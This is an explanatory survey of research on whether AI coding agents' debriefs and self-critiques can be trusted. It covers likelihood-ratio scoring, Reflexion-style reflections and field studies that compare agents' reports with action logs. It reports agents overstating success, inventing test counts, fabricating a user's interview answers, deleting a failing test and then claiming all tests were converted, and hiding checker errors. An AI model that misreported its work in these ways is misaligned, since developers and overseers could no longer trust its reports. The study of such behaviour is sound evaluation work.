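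A model can also write a correct check and then ignore it. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered numbers in a chain of thought but left a later self-checking step intact. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, but sometimes ignored it and gave a wrong one.

On this evidence, "wait" is a poor sign that a model has changed course, and a changed answer is a better one. With agents, a reader can also check for a changed action, which the harness records. No study appears to have tested whether "wait" in an agent's chain of thought, or "to my surprise" in its debrief, goes together with a change in what the agent did next.

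### How much should a sign count?

A sign is useful to the extent that it appears more often in genuine runs, where the result depended on the evidence, than in others. The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{genuine run})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{other run})}.$$

After seeing the sign, the reader multiplies their prior odds that the run was genuine by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

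As an invented example, suppose agents mention a dead end after 60% of genuine runs and 40% of others. The ratio is 60/40 = 1.5, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60% that the run was genuine. If the reader also checks the log and confirms a dead end in 50% of genuine runs but only 5% of others, the ratio is 10, and even odds become 10 to 1, or 91%. The last column repeats the calculation for a reader who initially thought only one run in five was genuine.

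| Sign (invented figures) | Genuine runs | Other runs | Ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end mentioned | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| Dead end confirmed in the log | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% | 71% |

Checking the log helps because runs without genuine reasoning are much less likely to have a confirmed dead end than to report one. On the same figures, finding no confirmed dead end would lower the probability of genuine reasoning only from 50% to 34%, because half of the genuine runs don't have one either.

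To get real figures, researchers would need to sort runs of the kind of task in question into genuine and other, using an independent test such as changing the evidence and rerunning the task. If many runs resemble the recalled run, whose log contains a good dead end, the true figure for other runs could be far above 5%.

The closest real data are about honesty. Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the record of each run. Of the 40 reports that claimed completion, 9 contradicted the record, but none of the 21 in which the agent admitted to partial completion or failure did. Such admissions therefore appeared in 21 of the 52 reports that did not contradict the record (40%) and in none of the 9 that did.

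Forty percent of the reports that matched the record admitted failure and none of the nine contradicted reports did, which makes the ratio infinite, but nine reports are too few to take this at face value. The true rate of admissions among contradicted reports could be as high as about 28% and still produce none in nine, and the ratio would then be only 1.4. A report that admits failure may also make fewer claims that the record could contradict. The comparison also can't show which agents reasoned, because it only separates reports that matched the record from reports that didn't.

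### Why the ratios can't be multiplied

The likelihood ratios for detail, dead ends and surprise can be multiplied together only if the three signs are independent within each group of runs. Among genuine runs, for example, accounts that mention a dead end must be no more likely than others to mention surprise. If the signs were independent and each had a ratio of 1.5 when the account only mentions it, the combined ratio would be about 3.4, which would turn even odds into a probability of 77%.

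Detail, dead ends and surprise probably aren't independent signs, because all three belong to one style of writing. A model that has learned to write like an engineer explaining a difficult bug will tend to include file names, a wrong turn and an unexpected result. In the extreme case, every account has either all three signs or none. The reader then learns no more from seeing three signs than from seeing one, so the probability should stay at 60%.

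For two signs $A$ and $B$, with $G$ for a genuine run and $N$ for another run, the correct calculation is

$$\frac{P(A, B \mid G)}{P(A, B \mid N)} = \frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(A \mid N)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, G)}{P(B \mid A, N)}.$$

The last fraction is how many times as often $B$ appears in genuine runs as in other runs, counting only accounts that contain $A$. If the writing style produces both signs, this fraction is close to 1.

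Checking the log removes only some of this overlap. A single print call can confirm the value in the account, the dead end and the surprise, so treating these as three confirmations counts the same event three times.

### A scored debrief

Here is an invented debrief from another attempt at the late-fee bug. The developer's prompt was: "`test_fee_on_due_date` fails because the function charges a fee. Please fix it." The agent gives this account:

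> 1. `test_fee_on_due_date` failed because the function charged a fee on the due date.
> 2. I suspected the time-zone conversion, so I printed both dates, and both were 31 March.
> 3. That surprised me, so I read the comparison in `fees.py` instead.
> 4. I also tried rounding the payment time to midnight, but that broke two other tests, so I undid it.
> 5. Changing `>=` to `>` fixed the bug, and all 48 tests pass.

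The complete transcript contains these steps:

- The agent reads the test.
- It writes, "The time-zone conversion probably moves the payment to 1 April."
- It prints the due date and the converted payment date. Both are 2026-03-31.
- It opens `fees.py`.
- It changes `>=` to `>`.
- It runs `test_fee_on_due_date`, which passes.

| Line | Sign | Comparison with the transcript | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
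| 1 | Detail | The prompt supplied the test's name and the symptom. | No credit |
| 2 | Detail | The print call returned this date for both values, before the edit. | Confirmed |
| 2–3 | Dead end | The dates ruled out the suspected cause, and the agent turned to a different one. | Confirmed |
| 3 | Surprise | The agent had predicted a different date, and its next call opened `fees.py`. | Confirmed |
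| 4 | Dead end | There is no such edit, no failure of other tests and no undoing. | Contradicted |
| 5 | Detail (the edit) | The edit is in the log, and the failing test passed after it. | Confirmed |
| 5 | Detail (the 48 tests) | The agent ran one test, and the number 48 appears nowhere. | Contradicted |

Line 4 is completely false, but without the transcript it would look like the best evidence in the account, because it describes an attempt, a reason and a change in one sentence. Line 2 is less dramatic, but it gives a value that the reader can find in the log.

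The three confirmed signs in lines 2 and 3 all depend on the same print call, so they count as one piece of evidence. With the invented ratio of 10, that evidence would raise even odds to 91%. This figure is doubtful because it leaves out the two false claims, which are also evidence and whose ratio nobody knows. Those claims show that this agent misreports its work, but, as in the short run, it may still have reasoned.

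The developer can check line 5 by running the whole test suite, but would still need a rerun with different dates to find out whether the printed dates mattered.

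## Self-critique: whether agents diagnose their own failures correctly

An agent can write "I could have tested more thoroughly" without looking at what happened, because the sentence fits almost any run. It sounds candid, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is little evidence that the agent examined the run.

A useful self-critique makes three claims that a reader can check:

- *Location*: it names the step that went wrong.
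- *Cause*: it gives the right reason why that step led to the failure.
- *Remedy*: it proposes a change that makes success more likely on a rerun.

Suppose the agent had edited the time-zone conversion in the billing code and the late-fee test still failed. It could write: "I edited the conversion without printing the dates first. They already matched, so the edit couldn't help. Next time I would print them before changing anything." A reader can check this by finding the edit in the action log, printing the dates, and rerunning the task with this advice in the prompt.

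### How to check a diagnosis

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* defines the *mistake step* as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. This step can come long before the first visible sign of trouble. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that only surfaces when tests fail much later. An agent that blames the failing test in this case has mistaken a symptom for the cause.

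Testing the remedy takes more than one successful rerun, because agents behave differently each time. *MASIF* (2026) replayed failed runs from a chosen step, once with the original step and once with a correction. In one set of runs on mathematics problems, replaying with no change already rescued 42.1% of the failures, and the correction brought no clear further benefit. In four of the seven configurations tested, it did. The effect of a correction is therefore a difference between two rescue rates ($RR$):

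$$\Delta RR = RR_{\text{fix}} - RR_{\text{no change}}.$$

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison and calls the unchanged replay a placebo. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a system that also inserts its repair message at the wrong step as a control. Such controls would show whether a self-critique's specific advice helps or whether any reminder to be careful would help as much.

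A remedy can work even if the stated cause is wrong. For example, the advice "Read the comparison in `fees.py` first" could help the next agent whatever had misled the previous one. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) test the cause separately. If an agent computes a total but never saves the required report, the proposed cause might be that it tends to stop once it has the answer. To test this, they would build new tasks that also require a saved file but use different data or formats, and check whether the same agent makes the same mistake.

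Of the 119 explanations tested this way, 40% didn't recur in any of the new tasks. Only 17% met the study's standard for a recurring behaviour, appearing in at least two-thirds of three or more new tasks. An explanation that doesn't recur may still be right about the original run, since some errors happen once. The agents included recent models such as Claude Opus 5. A separate model wrote the explanations, so these figures don't measure self-critique.

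### Reflexion: agents that learn from their own critiques

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that most later work on self-critique builds on. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A language model then reads the transcript and the score and writes a *reflection* on what went wrong. The harness adds the reflection to the agent's prompt for the next attempt, usually keeping at most three. The model doesn't change, so it can learn from earlier attempts only through these reflections.

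In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, agents with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts, while agents without them stopped improving earlier. On 50 hard programming problems, Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The model wrote its own tests in this experiment.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
| Reflections without tests | 52% |
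| Tests without reflections | 60% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its code was already right, and its edits made the code worse. The differences are small (8 percentage points is four problems), but they suggest that reflection helps when the model has specific evidence of the failure it is explaining.

Better results don't show that the reflections were correct. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1, where the lamp was, then went to desk 2 and twice tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent said it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the next attempt, it again took the mug first, then switched on the lamp at desk 1 and succeeded. The reflection had also noted where the lamp was, and this detail probably helped more than the diagnosis.

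Reflections didn't help on every task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent was not improving or writing useful reflections.

### Confident reflections on the wrong task

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, found that agents can store false reflections and keep repeating them. They analysed existing logs of Reflexion agents that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, and had up to 15 attempts at each of the 134 household tasks. For each task, they measured how often the agent repeated itself:

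$$\text{repetition rate} = \frac{\text{reflections that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections after the first}}.$$

Of the 50 tasks with at least one reflection, 16 had a repetition rate of 50% or more. None of the 121 reflections agents wrote on those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. One agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though it saw the correct task at the start of every attempt.

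Dixit and colleagues call this *memory confabulation*. The term covers more than confabulation about one's own reasons, because the agents were wrong about the task itself.

To find out whether the false reflections did harm, the researchers reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had taken seven and eight attempts in the original logs. The evidence of harm rests on these two tasks. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, and the paper is inconsistent about how the original agents did on them. A table lists between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each one, but its bottom row counts none as solved.

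As a remedy, Dixit and colleagues used a program to do part of the diagnosis. It searched the transcript for repeated actions and actions that had no effect, and added them to the prompt for the next reflection, along with the task description. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the new prompt restated the task and asked for exact object names. The agents solved only three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory.

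Without the remedy, GPT-4o mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object in all 142 reflections, so mistaking the task may be a problem of older models. But GPT-4o mini repeated itself about half the time and solved only two of the 16 tasks. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection can name the right object and still misdiagnose the failure.

They also found fewer repetitive reflections where the feedback was more specific. When agents learned only whether they had succeeded, reflections became repetitive in 32% of the household tasks and 82% of the shopping tasks examined. On programming problems, where a test result identified the failed check, the figure was 17% (4 of 23). These tasks differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits the programming experiment in *Reflexion*.

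### BenchTrace: scoring the diagnosis itself

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models diagnose failures correctly. The researchers collected transcripts from several models and agent designs on six kinds of task, including text adventures, household tasks, web shopping and travel planning. When an agent stopped improving, people pointed out its mistake so that it could go on to make new ones. Rule-based programs then removed transcripts that only repeated failures already in the collection, which left 1,821.

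Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, independently labeled each failure with the steps where it occurred, its type and its cause. A human expert resolved their disagreements about the failures that mattered most to the outcome. Their labels for the type of failure often differed, with agreement between 0.23 and 0.64 depending on the task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "right" cause is therefore partly a matter of judgment.

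The benchmark then asks a model three questions about a transcript:

- *Detection*: Did the agent's performance have room for improvement?
- *Localisation*: In which steps did it go wrong?
- *Diagnosis*: What type of mistake did it make there, and what caused it?

To score localisation, the researchers divide the number of steps that the answer $A$ shares with the true range $B$ by the number of steps in either:

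$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If the mistake runs from step 10 to step 19 and the model answers 12 to 21, the ranges share 8 of the 12 steps they cover together. The score is 0.67, just above the 0.6 needed to pass.

The two models tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, answered the detection question correctly about 94% of the time. But "yes" was nearly always right, because most of the transcripts contained failures and the prompt gave the agent's score. On travel planning, where the errors were subtler, accuracy fell to between 60% and 66%. Fewer than 30% of transcripts passed all three stages for either model, and failures were most common at the diagnosis stage.

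Huang and colleagues also tested whether correct diagnosis correlated with better behaviour later. They gave agents an earlier transcript containing a certain type of mistake, then placed them just before a point where a similar mistake had occurred. The table shows how often agents avoided mistakes in carrying out single steps, depending on whether they had answered correctly about the earlier transcript.

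| Correct answers about the earlier transcript | Avoided the mistake | Avoided it when an answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Detection and localisation | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Detection, localisation and diagnosis | 48.5% | 37.3% |

The difference for detection could easily be due to chance. Agents whose models had found the right steps did slightly worse than the rest, and only a fully correct diagnosis went with a clear improvement. An agent that says "I could have tested more" has only recognised that something went wrong, and that recognition predicted little about improvement. The comparison doesn't prove that correct diagnoses caused the improvement, because some mistakes may be both easier to diagnose and easier to avoid.

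A correct lesson can also be too narrow. One reflection on a text adventure included the rule that the restaurant "is a trap leading to death", which could help on a rerun of the same game but not in another one. When agents that had just learned from one text adventure moved to a different one, every learning method scored lower than an agent with no memory of earlier attempts. A reader should therefore test a proposed remedy by rerunning the same task before expecting it to work elsewhere.

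### Do newer models find their own errors?

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises early work, from 2023 and 2024, which found that models were unreliable at recognising their own mistakes and sometimes did worse after trying to correct them. The main difficulty was finding the errors rather than repairing them.

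*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed that models often missed an error in their own output but corrected the same error when someone else presented it. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning. Making the model continue with a word such as "But" or "However" prompted some of the missing corrections, so the models had the ability but often didn't use it.

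Locating errors in a long transcript was hard even when another agent had made them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested this on failures of multi-agent systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method for naming the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases but found the decisive step in only 14.2%.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models, including reasoning models, rate identical work as more correct when it appears to be their own. The bias seems to be stronger for poor work, where accurate self-critique matters most.

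Sabharwal and colleagues asked agents to revise their own long research reports without outside feedback. Scores barely changed, rising by 2.4 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.1 for GPT-4.1, and falling by 0.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from 2026. After revising, the DeepSeek agent met 26% of the grading criteria it had previously missed but failed 16% of those it had met. Some of these losses may have occurred because the agents rewrote the whole report each time, rather than because they misdiagnosed its flaws.

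When the agents instead received outside feedback on gaps in their research, their scores rose by 8 to 15 points. The comparison is biased towards outside feedback, because the model that wrote the feedback had seen which grading criteria each report failed. But it does show that the agents could improve their reports once they knew what was missing.

No study appears to have measured how often the strongest current models correctly diagnose their own runs, and the low scores in *BenchTrace* may not apply to them.

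### What a diagnosis shows about the original work

A wrong diagnosis is weak evidence that the agent did not reason during the task. Explaining a failure differs from doing the task because the agent has to work out what would have happened if one step had been different. An agent might print the two dates, draw the right conclusion and then make an unrelated mistake in its edit. If compaction later removes that part of the record, the agent may blame the time zone in its debrief even though its earlier reasoning was sound.

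A correct diagnosis is also weak evidence that the agent reasoned during the task. The models in *BenchTrace* were diagnosing stored transcripts, so they reached their correct diagnoses by reading. An agent can do the same with its own transcript, and by the debrief it often has the final test result as well. The agent in the recalled run could correctly advise reading the comparison before looking at time zones, even though it had decided on the edit before looking at either.

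Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers also works here if a fresh session of the same model acts as the observer. *Cross-Context Review* argues that a model reviews work more critically when the work isn't presented as its own, so the fresh session may even diagnose the failure better than the agent does.

As with dead ends, a self-critique is better evidence about the original work if the agent made it during the run and acted on it. For example, the agent might have undone its edit to the conversion and printed both dates before anyone asked what it would do differently.

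## Field studies that compare reports with action logs

Four field studies from 2026 tested the fifth sign, agreement with the transcript, on thousands of real coding sessions. They examined how coding agents report their work to developers.

Much of the evidence in the four studies comes from one dataset. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from public code repositories whose developers had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. The logs contain the developers' messages, the agents' replies, and the tool calls with their results. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions, but at least two of the studies used early releases with fewer than 6,000.

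### Matching claims to actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 of these sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. Sentences and tool calls can't be compared directly, so they sorted both into six action types:

- *READ*: inspecting files or searching
- *WRITE*: creating or editing files
- *EXECUTE*: running commands, tests or builds
- *NETWORK*: fetching something from the internet
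- *ORCHESTRATE*: managing a task list or other agents
- *OTHER*: anything else

A language model first extracted the steps from each agent's plan and the claims from its final report. This gave three sequences for each session: the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$.

Each claim was then matched to at most one action in the log. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first action whose target contained that name. A denial such as "I did not modify the configuration" counted as supported if no action touched the configuration. Slightly more than half of the claims fit neither rule, and a language model judged those.

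Matching by name finds the action that a claim is about, but doesn't show that the claim is true. The claim "I fixed the comparison in `fees.py`" would match the first call that opened `fees.py`, even if the agent never edited the file.

### Four measures

Three of the measures compare sequences of action types. Two of those use the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences, even if other steps come between them.

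*Divergence* is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order:

$$\text{Div} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}.$$

*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

$$\text{Om} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions matched by a claim}}{|L|}.$$

*Recoverability* measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model reads only the report and lists the actions it implies. The score is $F_1$, which combines the share of listed actions that are right (precision) with the share of real actions that the list includes (recall):

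$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The *repair index* is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}.$$

For example, suppose the agent in the late-fee case plans to read the function, edit the comparison and run the tests. It opens four files, makes the edit and stops. Its report claims that it read the code, fixed the comparison and ran the tests. The sequences are:

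- Plan: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE
- Log: READ, READ, READ, READ, WRITE
- Report: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | The log contains two of the three planned steps in order: 1 − 2/3 | 0.33 |
| Omission | The claims match two of the five actions: 1 − 2/5 | 0.60 |
| Recoverability | Precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/5 | 0.50 |
| Repair | The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log: 3/3 − 2/3 | 0.33 |

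Suppose the agent had honestly reported only that it read the code and fixed the comparison. Omission would still be 0.60, because the claim about the tests matched no action in the log. Repair would fall to 0, because both remaining steps occur in the plan and in the log.

### How much reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a mean omission of 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Mean recoverability was 0.202.

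These figures largely reflect how short the reports are, so they are not evidence of dishonesty. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session has an omission rate of at least 0.93, however honest the agent is. The median omission rate was only slightly higher, at 0.949.

Actions are also harder to recover from a report when the log is long. A reader who correctly lists four of 59 actions gets an $F_1$ of 0.13. A report that gives numbers, such as "I edited twelve files", would make the log easier to reconstruct.

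The omission measure also weights every action equally. Leaving out one of forty file searches counts as much as leaving out a failed test, although only the second would mislead a developer. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Readers therefore learn little from knowing that a report is incomplete unless they also know what is missing.

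Claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", made up 32% of the total. Developers most need to check these claims, but they often can't confirm them from a list of actions.

### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

The agents often departed from their plans. Among the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log, mean divergence was 0.357, and agents skipped an average of 28% of the planned steps. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code, so it was not a sign of poor work.

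The median repair index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index tended to rise with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). When agents had abandoned most of their plan, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan.

Some of this correlation is built into the formulas. If the agent carried out its whole plan in order, every step that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be positive. More generally, it follows from the definitions that

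$$\text{Rep} \leq \frac{|P|}{|R|} \times \text{Div}.$$

Divergence sets an upper limit on repair, so repair can be high only when divergence is high enough. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, which barely changed the result, but this adjustment doesn't remove the limit. Comparing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much of the correlation comes from the formulas alone.

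The share of reports that show repair also depends on the definition. It was 39% with the formula above but 73% with an alternative, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rejected because it penalises the difference in length between a short report and a long log.

Repair also doesn't show that a report is false. The index uses only the order and type of actions, so a completely accurate report could get a positive score if it describes the agent's edits before its searches.

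Even so, a developer should not treat agreement between an agent's plan and its report as confirmation, because the agent wrote both. The plan may include "run the tests" and the report "ran the tests" even if the tests never ran.

### A model judge that accepted too much

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also wanted to know how many claims were unsupported. They relied on the language model for claims that the rules could not place. To check its verdicts, a person decided whether any action in the log supported each of 99 such claims, without seeing the model's answers.

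| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model accepted 67% of the claims and the person accepted 36%. They agreed on 55 of the 99 (56%), but some agreement would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two judges who accept claims at these rates but otherwise choose at random, then

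$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.556 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} = 0.185,$$

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concluded that the check had failed and drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure, which was that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. Because the model was lenient, they consider this a lower bound.

Most of the model's errors were claims it wrongly accepted, so its rejections are more informative than its acceptances. The person agreed with 26 of its 33 rejections (79%) but only 29 of its 66 acceptances (44%). A developer who uses a model like this to check reports should take its rejections seriously but not rely on its acceptances.

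In one rejected claim, the agent said it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. The log showed only that it had inspected an earlier test run and read some files.

The person's verdicts are open to doubt. In an earlier round that offered "partial" as a third option, 77% of the verdicts were "partial", which suggests that many claims have some support in the log but are not fully true.

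The judge's leniency doesn't affect the omission figure much. A lenient judge matches too many actions to claims, so the true figure could only be higher.

### Which claims are false, and how often

Yang and colleagues examined false claims in more detail. They call a report unfaithful if it contains false or unsupported claims about the agent's actions and results. Faithfulness has a different meaning for explanations, which are faithful if they name what drove an action.

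To find clear cases, they looked for claims that the agent corrected, or admitted were wrong, after a developer challenged them. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven subtypes in four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities; wrong action history; wrong check outcomes | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10. |
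| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source; wrong object; wrong version | An agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version. |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Incomplete work; conditions not handled; intermediate results taken as proof | An agent reported all changes in place, but two controls on the same page still lacked the new drop-down menu. |
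| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes; incorrect technical rules | An agent stated as fact that an audio component carried no sound, when an earlier assessment had only suggested it might not. |

Most of these agents did real work but overstated the results. A reader who checks only whether the edits and test runs took place would miss many of the false claims.

The shares may not hold for all false claims, because the sample includes only those a developer noticed. Developers are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong explanation of a bug the agent fixed.

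Yang and colleagues estimated how common false claims are by checking 435 work reports from a separate random sample of sessions. One annotator compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They did not count a claim as false just because the agent had not run a test.

Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Among those, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. A reader who finds one false claim therefore has good reason to check the report's other claims.

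### Can a better checker help?

Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model. It extracts each checkable claim from a report, looks for the matching record, and uses the four categories as a guide to what could be wrong. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and just asked it to find any unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports.

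| | Simple question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that it caught | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Flagged claims that were really false | 78.8% | 90.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 80.4% | 93.1% |

*Macro-F1* is the average of two $F_1$ scores, one for detecting false claims and one for recognising accurate ones.

When asked the simple question, even this strong model missed about 40% of the false claims, so leniency is not limited to older or smaller models. FaithDetector shows that claim-by-claim instructions can reduce it considerably. However, Yang and colleagues did not separate the effect of their categories from that of the other instructions, and they warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

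FaithDetector also flagged some claims unnecessarily. In one session, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before, and the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file was there.

Model judges can also be too strict. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to search sessions for problems between developers and agents. The model flagged some behaviour based on its own judgement, when the developer had never complained about it. A second pass discarded 46% of the records. Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict may therefore depend on whether its task is to confirm claims or to look for failures. Anyone using such a judge should compare its verdicts with human ones on the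 same kind of material.

### Misleading messages and developers' complaints

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often agents oversell their success. Zhang did the study at Transluce, which develops tools for analysing agents, using about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. She counts an agent as overselling if a user who reads only its messages would think the work materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports, and if an accurate report would have been easy to give.

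Transluce reports that its judge, the language model Claude Opus 5, found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions but only 5.7% of Transluce's own. The judge classed the overselling as *severe*, meaning blatant or with serious consequences, in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. Transluce refined the judge by checking samples by hand and having a second model argue against verdicts of severe overselling, but gives no error rate for the final version.

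In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had chosen a particular option. It then saved a dozen invented decisions to a file, and the user asked where the answers had come from.

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions, counting only problems that developers raised themselves. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

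Misreporting grew as a share of all problems between February 2025 and April 2026, but the total number of problems per developer message fell over the same period, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. Some of the growth may also come from a shift towards command-line agents, for which misreporting makes up a larger share of problems. The increase was not statistically significant when command-line and code-editor sessions were considered separately.

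### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Claims without support in the log | 35% of claims |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with a false or unsupported claim | 37% of reports |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Sessions with overselling | 35% of sessions |
| Transluce, own sessions | Sessions with overselling | 6% of sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting among problems that developers raised | 23% of problems |

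The first three rates measure different things, although the numbers are close. A report usually contains several claims, so the share of reports with at least one false claim is higher than the share of claims that are false. FaithDetector's published scores imply that only about 20% of the claims in its test were false or unsupported. That figure is the one comparable to the 35% in the first row, and the gap probably reflects different standards as well as errors by the first study's judge.

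The figure from Tang and colleagues corresponds to about 3,600 episodes and is not a rate of misreporting per session. Even if each episode occurred in a different session, at most 18% of the sessions would be affected. The figure also leaves out false claims that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention.

The studies also looked at different parts of a session. Yang and colleagues chose one report from each session, while Transluce's judge checked every message to the user. The judge counted a misleading message even if the agent corrected it later, but did not count inaccuracies that would not affect what the user did next.

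The four studies also do not confirm one another independently, because they all use data from SWE-chat, and any peculiarity of SWE-chat will affect them all. Two used only SWE-chat, more than half of Transluce's sample came from it, and it supplied 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed. Yang and colleagues also took the cases for their eleven subtypes from the misreports that Tang and colleagues had found.

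The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and most of them used Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. The rate of overselling was much lower in Transluce's own sessions, which shows how much it can vary with other users, tasks and models. A developer therefore can't assume that a third of the reports from a different agent will contain a false claim.

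In all four studies, researchers or models had to work from incomplete records to determine what had happened. Controlled experiments such as OverclaimBench avoid this by fixing the facts in advance.

### What a match with the log establishes

A match with the log can establish what work an agent did but not why, as the recalled run shows. The faulty technical explanations that Yang and colleagues found concern the code rather than the agent's reasons. A developer can test a claim about the code, such as "The test failed because the function used `>=`", by changing the comparison and rerunning the test. None of the four studies tested statements about the agent's own reasons, such as "I looked at the comparison because the dates matched".

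The visible reasoning in these sessions would not have helped much. Only 11.5% of sessions in the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used contained any. These passages were probably summaries, and half of them were no longer than 40 characters.

Even fuller reasoning is more useful for exposing a false report than for confirming a true one. In another session that Zhang describes, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that all the tests had been converted. In the case of the invented interview answers, the reasoning and the report agreed, and only the empty replies in the log showed that both were false.

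### The log's own limits

How complete an action log is depends on the calls the agent chose to make. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". The agent saw that 236 files had been checked and reported "All clean." The log was accurate, but it would not have shown any errors, and a later run found one.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that even a full log does not cover the outcome of the session. If the agent reports that the late-fee fix will work for customers, the developer has to check the running service.

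The harness must also store the log where the agent can't alter it for the log to be useful as an independent check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the log with a second record that the agent does not write, to find out whether anything is missing. If the agent claims that it pushed its fix, for example, the second record could be the code host's list of pushes.

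## Controlled experiments on what agents report

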